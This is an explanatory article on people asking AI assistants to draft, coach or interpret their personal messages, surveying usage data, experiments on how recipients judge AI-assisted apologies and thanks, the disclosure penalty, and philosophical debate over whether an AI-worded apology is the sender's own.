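# How AI assistants should respond when people ask them to handle their personal relationships

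## What do people ask assistants to do in their relationships?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers requests made in ordinary language. People first used these programs for searching and office work. Many now also ask them for help with personal relationships, such as writing an apology, softening a reply to a parent, ending a romance or explaining what a partner's text message means. Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for communication between people in which an AI changes, improves or writes the messages. The sender is the person who uses the assistant, and the recipient is the person who gets the message, often without knowing that an assistant was involved.

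Suppose a woman forgot her sister's birthday dinner, and her sister has stopped answering her. She tells an assistant, "Help me apologise to my sister." It is unclear how much of the work she wants to hand over, and the assistant could respond in at least seven ways.

| Kind of help | What the assistant does with the apology | Who finds the words |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Fixes the spelling and grammar of what she has written | She does |
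| Commenting | Points out that her second line reads like an excuse | She does |
| Coaching | Asks what she regrets and what hurt her sister, then leaves her to write | She does |
| Rehearsing | Plays the sister, so that she can practise the phone call | She does, aloud |
| Drafting | Writes an apology that she can send as it stands | The assistant |
| Scripting | Writes the apology, and then her answer to every reply | The assistant, turn by turn |
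| Interpreting | Offers a reading of what the sister's messages mean | No one yet, though the reading colours whatever she writes next |

The most important distinction is between drafting and coaching. In drafting, the assistant writes text that the sender can send unchanged. In coaching, which researchers also call AI-guided communication, the assistant helps the sender work out what to say, but the sender writes the message. The two can overlap in practice, since a sender may rewrite most of a draft, and an assistant's comment may include a replacement sentence ready to paste.

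*Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), a Time magazine article, collects accounts from clinicians and researchers of people who paste in a boyfriend's text and ask what it really means, practise hard conversations, or ask afterwards whether they handled one well. Jimmie Manning, who studies communication at the University of Nevada, described young people who use a chatbot's verdict on a parent or partner as a "receipt", or proof that they were right. His students say the other person usually responds by making excuses or rolling their eyes.

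People also admit to having AI write their personal messages, and usage logs contain cases of it. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a box in a San Francisco park where the artist Olivia Tai invited passers-by to confess their AI secrets. One person wrote, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Others admitted using AI to write a breakup text and a birthday letter for a girlfriend's grandmother. Tai took the confessions as a sign of at least a little guilt. That inference is weaker because she chose the word "confession" herself, but Danielle Hass of Kennesaw State University got a similar result in experiments with imagined scenarios. People who had used AI before felt as guilty about using it for personal messages as people who had not.

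How much AI help people accept in dating depends a good deal on how far the relationship has gone. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, reports that daters most often use AI to draft messages to possible matches and interpret theirs, though it gives no figure. A 25-year-old student in the story understood why someone might use AI to write an opening line, but would consider later AI-written messages a "small red flag". A 27-year-old business owner would rather get an AI-written farewell after a few dates than hear nothing. A 22-year-old would not reply to anyone she knew was sending AI-written messages.

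### How many people do it

Surveys find that asking for advice is common. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 US adult citizens in April about whether they had ever used AI for various tasks. A quarter had used it to "get advice on a personal matter", and half said they would not consider doing so. A personal matter can be a debt or a job, so this is a loose measure of how many people ask for relationship advice.

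Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to relationships. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, had YouGov screen 4,031 internet-using US adults in May and question 1,000 who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one social or emotional purpose. Such users made up 27% of the adults screened. The list of purposes included entertainment, which two-thirds of the group chose, so the 27% reveals little about relationships. The narrower questions are more useful:

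- 53% of the group agreed that they consult AI when they need advice about "difficult situations with other people".
- 38% had asked for advice on personal matters "like relationships, friendships, life choices".
- 29% had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships.
- 17% had role-played scenarios they might face, which is the nearest the survey comes to rehearsal.

The 53% is equivalent to about one in seven of all internet-using adults. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found a similar share, one in ten, using chatbots for emotional support, though it asked a different question.

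There is less data on how often people have AI write their messages. In February 2026, YouGov asked 2,442 US adults about the AI features built into their messaging apps. In the previous month, 13% had used one to draft a message from scratch, 13% to rewrite or edit a message, and 8% to generate suggested replies. Two-thirds hadn't used any built-in AI feature. The question excludes messages written in ChatGPT and pasted into a messaging app, and it doesn't separate messages to family or friends from messages to businesses.

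The April survey has the same weakness, because its figures don't separate out messages to a partner, relative or friend. It found that 20% of respondents had used AI to "write an email to someone". Among people who use AI for writing of any kind, 45% had it reword particular sentences, 22% had it write whole documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14% sent whole ones unedited. We can therefore only guess how many people have had an assistant write to someone they love. More people may be willing to delegate their messages than currently do. In June, 28% of 1,126 adult citizens told YouGov that they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages, and reply for them, with no human oversight.

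Percentages from the companies' own records are much smaller, mainly because the companies count conversations or messages rather than people, and someone who asks about a quarrel once may ask about spreadsheets many times. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations with Claude in March and April. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and software identified about 38,000 of these in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Relationships accounted for 12% of those, or about 0.7% of the filtered sample.

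The software looked for "Should I…?" questions, so it could easily have missed a request just to write an apology. An earlier study, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivated them. The instructions for its sorting software, printed in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), put "composing comforting messages for others" under "other". The study therefore counted requests for advice on comforting a grieving friend as affective, but not requests only for a message to send.

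According to Newsday, OpenAI groups casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection into a broad category called "self-expression". That category more than doubled from August 2024 to June 2026, when it reached 9% of all ChatGPT messages. In an earlier breakdown covering every subject, OpenAI classed 49% of messages as "asking" and 40% as "doing", which includes drafting text.

### Why frequent use is not the same as dependence

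These numbers don't measure how much people have come to need the help. Competence is what the sender can do in a relationship without the assistant. Dependence is reliance that lowers a person's ability or willingness to act without it. The definition includes willingness because a man may be able to write to his father but no longer dare to send anything without having the assistant check it.

People can use an assistant every day without becoming less able to manage their relationships themselves. Tai and University of Bristol researcher Scott Claessens told the Associated Press that AI help could be justified for couples who do not share a native language and for people with dyslexia. A dyslexic woman might have every message corrected for years and still be just as able to decide what to tell her husband. Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in the June story, asks chatbots for help starting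 conversations on dating apps but has no trouble starting them in person. Occasional users can also become dependent. A man who consults an assistant four times a year, only for apologies, is dependent on it if he has stopped apologising without it.

In the Elon survey of 1,000 people, 36% used chatbots daily for some purpose, but only 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", and 36% would not miss it at all. Missing something is weak evidence of dependence, since people miss things they can do without. A fifth of the group had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent. Chat logs are weak evidence too. Anthropic acknowledged in the 2025 study that it had not followed individual users or collected data over time, which made emotional dependency hard to study. Finding out whether a person has become dependent requires seeing how they manage without the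 assistant.

Most of the evidence on that point so far is clinical anecdote, and it is mixed. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whom Haupt interviewed, has seen socially anxious people finally ask someone out with a message Gemini helped them write. She has also seen people so dependent on AI-generated replies that they describe feeling like strangers in their own relationships.

### What people wanted when they were ending a relationship

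Surveys show that people ask for help, but seldom show what kind they would choose. In *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had been through a breakup in the previous three years, 12 with a romantic partner and 9 with a close friend. They recruited participants through Slack channels and posters at the University of Washington, and most were between 18 and 29. The interviews took place in the last three months of 2023 and usually lasted about half an hour. Participants didn't try any tools. The interviewers asked them to imagine what technology might have done for them, then showed them sketches of ideas such as an AI that analyses text messages or one that helps to write a kind message. The study therefore reflects people's hopes and fears at a time when chatbots were far weaker than they are now.

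Before the breakup, people mostly wanted to understand their own thoughts and feelings. Their friends weren't always forthcoming, and one participant found out only afterwards that nobody had liked the boyfriend. People imagined an assistant giving a second opinion from outside their circle, pointing out warning signs, reading the other person's messages and helping to plan the conversation. One wanted the assistant to act as a coach and ask questions that would help them find the answer, "instead of just telling me directly".

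During the breakup, participants instead wanted help with wording. They remembered being too blunt, or talking for hours without getting to the point, and wanted to be direct without being cruel. One described rewriting the same message over and over because it never sounded right. Several liked the idea of a neutral mediator who could keep both sides calm. Many also felt that a decent person breaks up face to face, but one participant had found talking in person physically threatening and needed to break up by text. An assistant that steered everyone towards talking in person would have served that participant badly.

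Afterwards people wanted reassurance that they had done the right thing, prompts for a journal, and company at hours when their friends were busy.

Participants also had specific worries. Some did not want an AI's view to influence a decision that they thought should be theirs. Some thought a message written by an AI would be less honest than a clumsy one of their own. Others expected generic answers, since the AI had never met the person concerned, or advice that favored Western assumptions about couples. They worried about their own privacy, and two also worried about the other person's, because pasting in a partner's or friend's texts without asking seemed wrong to them. The participant who kept rewriting the message said that AI would be helpful for that, but also said, "I just wouldn't want to be dependent on it."

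That participant was thinking about two different effects, and both matter whenever someone asks for this kind of help. The first is how the message affects the relationship, such as whether the sister who reads the apology believes it, and whether she would still believe it if she knew how it was written. The second is how the help affects the sender's own ability to apologise, which shows only when she next has to do it without an assistant. An apology drafted by an assistant may mend the quarrel without making the woman any better at apologising, and she may learn from struggling through one alone even if it is badly received.

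## How do recipients judge a message that an AI helped to write?

A sister reading an apology for a forgotten birthday dinner wants to know whether the sender is really sorry, and she may have only the words to judge by. Since 2019, several research teams have found that people think less of someone who sends a warm message if they learn that an AI helped write it, even when the words are the same.

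Researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a good apology takes time and thought, so writing one shows that the sender finds the relationship worth the effort, and an assistant removes most of that effort. The second is that a message is evidence of the sender's character. Warm people find it easier to write warm messages than cold people do, so a kind message is good evidence of a kind sender, unless an assistant helped, because then a cold person could have sent the same message.

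Both explanations could be right, since effort is part of what makes a message hard to fake. But the second, that AI help weakens whatever evidence a message gives, surprisingly predicts that an accusation written with AI should make its sender look less cold. If people simply disapproved of using AI, the accusation should make its sender look even worse.

### How much a message reveals about its sender

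In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested this prediction in two online studies with 399 people in the United States. Participants imagined that they and a friend called John belonged to a group planning a neighbourhood fair. One of the two had organised the fair with the other's help, and people at a community meeting had harshly criticised the plan. John then sent a text in which he either apologised for his bad suggestions or blamed the participant for theirs. Half the participants saw a label stating that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". ChatGPT had written all the messages, and the wording was the same with or without the label.

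The 119 participants in the first study rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate the way John did, from 1 to 9, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings into a signal-validity score, which measures how well a message distinguishes warm people from cold ones:

signal validity for warmth = *W* / (*W* + *C*)

*W* is the rating for a warm person and *C* the rating for a cold one. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell the two apart. Higher scores suggest warmth and lower scores suggest coldness.

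The ratings in this example are invented. A woman reads John's apology without the label. She thinks a warm person would be very likely to write it (8) and a cold person unlikely to (2), so the score is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80. With the label, she still gives the warm person 8, because warm people use AI too. But she now thinks a cold person could easily have sent it, so she raises that rating to 6. The score falls to 8 / (8 + 6) = 0.57, even though her rating for the warm person hasn't changed.

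In the results, the apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, while the blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50. On average, participants who saw the label thought that neither message revealed much about John. The label's effect clearly depended on the type of message, but only the change for the apology was statistically significant on its own. The change for the blaming message could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

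The second study had 280 participants and added two messages, one in which John thanked the participant and one in which he bragged. This time people rated John himself on eight traits, such as how kind and trustworthy he seemed, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a warmth score from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
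| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The drops in ratings for apologies and thanks are large, at about 1.3 and 0.9 times the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings varied. The rises for bragging and blame are too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.40 and p = 0.57), yet the paper's abstract states that an AI-assisted accusation makes the sender look less cold. The data support a weaker claim, that the label greatly lowers ratings of the sender when the message is warm and has no detectable effect when it isn't.

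That still counts against the idea that people judge senders more harshly for any use of AI. However, the unlabelled brag and accusation both scored almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. Participants didn't find John particularly cold even without the label, so it had little room to make him seem less cold, and a crueller message would have been a better test. Some support for such an effect comes from an earlier experiment that Khadpe and colleagues cite, in which people blamed their conversation partner less for a chat that went badly if they knew an AI had been involved.

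Participants who saw the label explained why they thought John had used AI, and most were charitable. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, 30 that the topic was sensitive, and 22 that he was short of time. Only 11 mentioned laziness, and 9 a lack of regard for the recipient. Participants rated him as less competent, at 4.09 instead of 4.70, but they seem to have thought he probably meant what he said.

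Even with the label, participants rated John on the warm side of the scale after his apology. The study had no group in which John sent nothing, so it doesn't show whether someone who would otherwise never apologise is better off sending an apology that an AI helped to write. For the people in the previous section who put off difficult messages, that comparison is the more important one.

### Does it matter that the help came from an AI?

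Friends and relatives have long helped people write difficult letters, and recipients may dislike that too. Liu, Kang and Wei (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, asked 208 people to imagine a close friend who supported them, gave them advice or celebrated their birthday. The friend did this alone, with help from an AI or with help from another person. Participants thought the friend who used AI had made less effort than the friend who had no help. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of where they stood in it.

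Help from another person did not differ significantly from help from an AI on any of these measures, or on how appropriate people thought it was. This suggests that people mind the friend handing over part of the job, whether to a person or an AI. The study had only about 70 people for each kind of help, though, so it could have missed a modest difference. In *What if I Use Help for This?*, a related study of 25 things that friends do for each other, Wei, Kang and Liu found that people thought outside help less appropriate the more sincere effort an activity required, whether the help came from an AI or a person.

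People seem to object to more than the saved effort when someone uses AI to write a personal message. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) ran six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people for using AI on practical tasks, such as writing computer code or a daily schedule, and personal ones, such as love letters, apology notes and wedding vows. Participants criticised the use of AI far less for the practical tasks, although it saves effort there too. When someone used it for a personal message, they considered that person less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, and thought less of the message as well.

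Using AI to save effort therefore does the most damage when people take effort as a sign of caring. People don't need a colleague to work hard on a timetable, but many would like to think that their partner put some effort into their wedding vows. Claessens and colleagues also found that the penalty for using AI in personal messages persisted even when the sender had finished the message without AI, had a good reason for using it, and was honest about it.

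A smaller share of AI writing does less harm to a reader's opinion of the author, but even a small share can do some. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan each read four texts and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, highlighted the sentences in question and asked for new ratings. An AI had actually produced all the texts and the percentages were made up, so the same letter could be labelled 10% AI for one reader and 90% AI for another.

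Ratings fell further as the percentage rose. Likability and trustworthiness fell most for writing meant to maintain a relationship, such as an email to a friend after a long silence, a letter of thanks or a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. On a seven-point scale, the author's likability fell about half a point more for these texts than for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry, and trustworthiness fell about a third of a point more. Perceived competence fell less for the personal letters than for the factual texts.

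One reader learned that AI had written 10% of an apology letter and commented, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." But comments on the personal letters were divided. In 29, readers said AI had no place in such a letter, and in another 29 they found its use acceptable or said it made no difference. People who knew more about AI tended to be more tolerant. The method may somewhat exaggerate the falls in ratings, since asking people to rate an author twice and explain any change encourages them to find one.

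### When nobody mentions the AI

People usually aren't told whether an AI helped to write a message they receive. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied what people assume in that situation. In November 2024 they showed each of 647 US adults one of four emails, all written by ChatGPT but presented as coming from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter for a job or a colleague's feedback on a project.

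The researchers divided participants into four groups. They told one group that Alex had written every word, and another that Alex had generated the entire email with a chatbot and changed nothing. A third group learned that it could be either. The last group received no information and had no reason to think that the study was about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, authenticity and thoughtfulness. The scores below are in standardised units, in which zero is the average across all the groups:

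- Alex wrote it: 0.39
- No information: 0.43
- It could be either: 0.13
- A chatbot wrote it: −0.94

The gap between the first group and the last is 1.69 standard deviations, larger than either of the drops that Khadpe and colleagues found. The label in their study mentioned only "parts" of the message, whereas Alex had the chatbot write all of it. The comments were also harsher. One participant called Alex "lazy and insincere", a judgement few people made of John. Some AI help may make a message weaker evidence of warmth, while sending a chatbot's text untouched may count as evidence against the sender.

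People who had no information rated Alex as highly as people who knew that Alex had written the email. They appear not to have considered AI at all. Raising the possibility was enough to lower the ratings, but not by much, and Zhu and Molnar used the size of the drop to estimate how likely people thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that an uncertain reader's rating is a weighted average of the two certain ones:

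rating when unsure = (1 − *p*) × rating if human + *p* × rating if AI

Here *p* is how likely the reader thinks it is that a chatbot wrote the message. The drop from 0.39 to 0.13 is about a fifth of the drop from 0.39 to −0.94, so *p* is about one in five. The estimate for the friend's thank-you message was 18%.

A guess of one in five may be reasonable, or even slightly suspicious, although Zhu and Molnar considered it too trusting. They compared it with the 46% of their participants who had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone. That comparison is misleading because the 46% includes anyone who had done so even once, whereas readers were judging a single message. On average, participants had used a chatbot for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably not for every message they sent on those days. The stronger evidence of misplaced trust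 is that people with no information rated Alex as if the chance were zero.

People also trusted those close to them more. They guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues.

A second experiment seven months later produced the same pattern. It involved 654 more adults and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). Participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew that a chatbot had written it gave lower estimates of all three. The differences in estimated mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

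That fits both explanations at the start of this section, since effort is the first and accuracy is close to the second. It doesn't establish causation, because people who already dislike a sender may well assume the sender made no effort. Participants who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than anyone else, which surprised Molnar. Both experiments are at least a year old, and people may have become more wary since.

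Live conversations show a similar gap between what people suspect and what actually happened. The main study, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), is older than most of the tools people use today. In it, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly chose who could use Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that a person can send with one tap. Nobody could see whether their partner had them, so any difference in how people felt about partners who did had to come from the messages themselves.

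Suggested replies made up about 14% of all messages. People felt closer to partners who used more of them and saw those partners as more cooperative, probably because the suggestions tended to be cheerful. But when people believed that a partner was using a lot of suggestions, they felt less close and saw the partner as less cooperative. They were bad at guessing who did. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, where 0 would mean that their guesses were worthless and 1 that they ranked their partners perfectly. Some people must therefore have been judged less favorably for AI help they hadn't used.

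The random assignment provides good evidence that the suggestions improved partners' opinions. The finding about suspicion is only a correlation, and the bad impression may have caused the suspicion. A partner who sent curt or distracted answers could have seemed both unfriendly and automated. Tapping "Sounds great!" in a chat with a stranger is also very different from having an assistant write a love letter.

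### Does it help to tell the recipient?

Senders lose goodwill by telling recipients that AI helped, compared with recipients never finding out. Every experiment above with a label or an explicit statement points that way, and honesty didn't remove the penalty in the studies by Claessens and colleagues. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a work email or a social media post about remote working. Participants trusted it less and found it less authentic if AI had written it or helped to, but they also said that disclosing the use of AI was important. The researchers call this a "disclosure paradox", because people who ask for openness and then punish it give senders a reason to keep quiet. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, found that readers think disclosure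 more necessary than writers do.

The ratings from Zhu and Molnar suggest how strong the incentive to stay silent is. A sender who says nothing scores 0.43 if the recipient never learns the truth, and one who admits to having a chatbot write everything scores −0.94. If the recipient has a one-in-four chance of finding out, discovery would have to lower the sender's score to about −5 before silence became the worse choice on average, and hardly anyone's score could fall that far over a single email. But this calculation covers one message to one reader. In a marriage, a husband may mind the concealment more than the use of a chatbot, and finding out about one message can make him doubt all the earlier ones.

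There is little experimental evidence on how people react when they find out later that AI helped write a message. The closest comparison is *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Readers who knew from the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it, but they still trusted the organisation behind it. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards trusted the source substantially less. A partner could react in the same way, but the comparison is limited because people don't read public health messages to learn how the sender feels about them. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examined public posts about AI-written romantic messages and found far more negative reactions to disclosure than positive ones, but people may be more likely to post about a disclosure that went badly.

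Recipients' judgments also depend on what kind of help the sender discloses. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher on apologies at work. People thought an apology written with AI was less authentic and were less willing to forgive its sender, but the effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the message or corrected its grammar. A man probably has little to lose by telling his wife that an assistant fixed his spelling, but much more by telling her that it wrote their anniversary card.

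### Can imagined friends stand in for real ones?

In these experiments, apart from the chats about policy, people judged a message from a stranger or an imagined person. This lets researchers keep the words the same and change only what people know about their origin. Studies in the United States, Britain and Japan all found that people think less of a sender when they know that AI helped with a warm personal message. It would be surprising if real friends and couples felt the opposite.

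These ratings may not predict how people would treat a real friend. Participants rated John or Alex within minutes of learning about the AI, with nothing at stake and no chance to reply. Khadpe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any effect on behaviour, so we don't know whether a friend whose warmth rating falls from 5.83 to 4.75 would get a cooler reply, lose the friendship, or see the effect fade within days.

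Real recipients also have years of other evidence about the sender. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, we can use the signal-validity score to show roughly why this matters. A score of 0.75 means that a warm person is three times as likely as a cold one to send the apology, and a score of 0.50 means that they are equally likely to. If a reader starts out thinking it 50% likely that John is warm, an unlabelled apology raises that to 75% and a labelled one leaves it at 50%, a difference of 25 percentage points. If a sister is already 90% sure that the sender is warm, the unlabelled apology would raise that to 96% and the labelled one would leave it at 90%, a difference of only 6 points.

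By that reasoning, people who know each other well should care less about the label than strangers do. They are also more likely to notice when a message doesn't sound like the sender. Nobody in these experiments knew how Alex normally writes, but a wife knows whether "heartfelt" is a word her husband uses. The finding that people rarely suspect AI is therefore least reliable for the closest relationships, where the recipient can compare a message with hundreds of earlier ones.

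Knowing someone well doesn't answer every question about them. The sister may be certain that the sender is a kind person in general, but she wants to learn from the apology whether the sender is sorry for missing her birthday dinner. She may have no more idea of that than a stranger would, so the label could hurt the sender with her sister nearly as much as it hurt John with people who had only imagined him.

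## Is a message still the sender's own if an AI worded it?

A woman who is sorry she missed her sister's birthday dinner might have an assistant write the apology, agree with every word and send it. On one view, the apology is hers because the regret is hers. On another, she skipped part of apologising by not working out what to say herself.

*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, by Skyler Wang and Isabella Luppi of McGill University, analyses 131 public items about AI in romantic communication from 2023 to 2026. Some people in this material consider an AI-worded message the sender's own, and others don't. Sixty-two items came from people who had used AI to write or interpret messages, 26 came from people on the receiving end, and the rest were journalism, advice, commentary, satire and advertising. Search phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me" favoured hidden and disputed use,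 so the collection is good evidence of how people argue about the practice but poor evidence of how common each attitude is.

Wang and Luppi distinguish "feeling labour", the work of having and living with an emotion such as remorse, from "articulation labour", the work of turning that emotion into words a partner can take in. Anyone can write the text for the sender, but they can't feel the remorse for them. Senders most often described the assistant as a kind of translator. "I knew I was sorry," one wrote, but every attempt to say it came out defensive. Others wanted to check that a message didn't sound cold, or to avoid making a fight worse. If the distinction is right, Wang and Luppi suggest, people should want more help with apologies and tactful complaints than with intense but formulaic messages, a prediction they leave for others to test.

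Critics in the same collection rejected the distinction. If you need AI to write your apology, one argued, "it isn't really coming from you."

The study's other idea is the "covert triad". The sociologist Georg Simmel argued that a relationship between two people fundamentally changes when a third joins, because the third can mediate, take sides or share secrets with one of them. Wang and Luppi think an assistant becomes such a third party when it interprets the partner and suggests what to say, but not when it only corrects spelling. The triad is covert because the recipient believes only two parties shaped the exchange.

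Recipients who found out that an AI had worded a message were often furious. One woman learned that ChatGPT had written every card her husband gave her and several months of his apologies. The most popular reply to her post said, "It's the lying about it that would be the dealbreaker for me." Another recipient asked why a partner couldn't have put even a little soul into an apology. A few reacted differently, including a woman who was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided that it showed he cared, and it led to some difficult conversations. In another couple, both partners asked ChatGPT's voice mode to "translate" for them during a recurring argument about chores, so both knew it was involved.

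The popular reply is about deception, while the complaint about soul is about work the sender didn't do. Most of these stories involve both, so it is hard to tell how much each matters.

### Greeting cards and helpful friends

The words in a greeting card are borrowed, but nobody is deceived. One person in Wang and Luppi's collection defended AI messages by comparing them to cards, saying that choosing a nice card is also about the thought behind it. People have accepted printed verses from their relatives for generations, so a loving message doesn't always need original wording.

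*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined sending loved ones emotional messages, including birthday cards, love letters and emails of appreciation. In every scenario, people expected to feel guiltier if AI had written the message than if they had written it themselves. They expected to feel no guilt about a card with a printed message, but as much guilt about a message a friend had secretly written as about one written by AI.

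The researchers attribute the guilt to a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who wrote the words and who appears to have written them. A greeting card creates no such gap because everyone knows the buyer didn't write the verse. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026), the doctoral dissertation that contains the five experiments, also reports that guilt was stronger when the recipient was close to the sender and weaker when the message was never delivered.

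The result for undelivered messages supports the deception explanation best. Someone who has an AI write a love letter skips the work of writing it whether or not the letter is delivered, so delivery shouldn't matter much if skipping the work caused the guilt. But an undelivered letter also matters less in general, which could reduce guilt of any kind. The participants were only imagining the situation, and the researchers' article gives no figures for how guilty they felt.

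Senders and recipients may be bothered by different things, so being honest about using AI may ease a sender's guilt without satisfying the recipient. The guilt seems to come mainly from taking false credit, but in the British experiments by Claessens and colleagues, people still thought less of senders who were honest about using AI.

A friend's help is the other common comparison. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, uses it to argue that the problem isn't specific to machines. A recipient could reasonably be disappointed to learn that a teenager's mother wrote the apology, or that a university paid a freelancer to express its sympathy. In her harder case, a man writes a love letter, breaks up with the woman he wrote it for, and sends the same letter to his next girlfriend. He wrote every word and may mean it all now, but most people would still mind, because he wasn't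 thinking of the new girlfriend when he wrote it.

That example counts against the view that authorship settles the matter, since writing the words yourself isn't enough if you wrote them for someone else. It also suggests that recipients value the work because it makes the sender think about them in particular. A greeting card involves some of this thought, since the buyer had to choose one the recipient would like.

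### Does apologising require finding the words?

Using an AI's wording may matter more for an apology than for a message that only reports a feeling. Philosophers call an utterance "performative" when saying it does something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) treats apologies in the same way. Weirich extends this idea, arguing that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation and putting love into words is itself an act of love. If so, someone who sends an AI-drafted message has left out part of the act.

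Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, develops the argument through an invented couple, Jamie and Kia. During a quarrel, Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews its replies and sends them. The replies say what Jamie means, better than Jamie could have said it, and the quarrel ends. Many people feel that Jamie has wronged Kia, and Battisti finds the usual explanations incomplete:

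- Jamie hid the use of ChatGPT. But Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had told her.
- Jamie made too little effort. But some people apologise well with hardly any effort, and nobody blames them for it.
- Jamie doesn't care enough about the relationship. But someone who is insecure about their own words may look for help because they care.

Battisti's own explanation is that some duties can't be handed over. He can pay a gardener if he is bad at mowing the lawn, but he can't send a psychologist to comfort his partner when her sister dies, even if the psychologist would do it better. He calls duties like the second "authenticity-based obligations", and thinks apologising to a partner is one. To fulfil it, Jamie has to go through the thinking and feeling that produce the apology, and the apology has to fit the person Kia has come to know. A chatbot given all Jamie's old messages might imitate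 Jamie perfectly, but Jamie would still not have done the thinking.

He applies the same standard to friends. Neither a friend nor an assistant does harm by asking questions until Jamie understands the quarrel, but a friend who dictates the replies creates the same problem as ChatGPT. Friends do this less often because they may be busy, bad at apologies or unwilling, whereas an assistant is nearly always available and rarely refuses.

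Helmreich (2013), in *More than Words*, gives a different account of apology that is more favourable to using someone else's words. He notes that people can want an apology, and be entitled to one, when they already know that the other person is sorry, so the point can't be to report a feeling. He argues that to apologise is to treat the injured person as someone you owe, and to commit to going on treating them that way. He thinks that even a country or a company can apologise sincerely, because sincerity depends more on commitments and readiness to act than on emotions.

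Helmreich wrote this long before ChatGPT, but it bears on both views. Speechwriters often write governments' apologies, and if those can be sincere, so can an apology drafted by an AI. The woman who missed the dinner has apologised if she accepts what the message commits her to and acts on it, for instance by being there next year. But the defence that "the feelings are mine" is weaker than it looks, because she could feel terrible and send a beautiful apology without committing herself to anything.

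She can only commit herself to what she has understood. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) describes the philosopher Nick Smith's idea of a "categorical" apology, the most serious kind, which among other things acknowledges what happened, accepts responsibility and sets no conditions. Rote apologies are at the other extreme, though they may still have some value as politeness. An assistant can easily write a rote apology for being ten minutes late. For a serious one, it has only what the woman told it, so its draft may have her apologize for taking her sister for granted when she was really avoiding their mother. A practical test is whether she could explain each sentence if her sister called and asked about it. People usually reach that understanding by struggling with the wording, as Weirich and Battisti assume, but a long talk with a friend or questions from an assistant might also help them reach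 it.

Many senders also rewrite the AI's draft. Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, argues that this kind of reflective co-authorship can make a relationship more authentic. In his version of the story, Jamie keeps adjusting the prompt and editing the answer until it seems right, and may learn some new words. Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, replies that Kia can't tell which parts came from Jamie, so she can at best suspend judgement and see whether Jamie gets better at apologising. He would limit the assistant to a proofreader's work, such as fixing typos, translating, or pointing out a passage that Kia might misread.

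The reply seems too strict. Kia can't see how much thought went into an unaided message either, and people copy phrases from songs, films and their parents without knowing it. Battisti accepts such borrowing if the phrases come out of Jamie's own thinking about Kia, but a heavily edited draft could also meet that condition. Battisti's idea of waiting to see whether Jamie improves is more useful, because it would show how the help affects Jamie over time.

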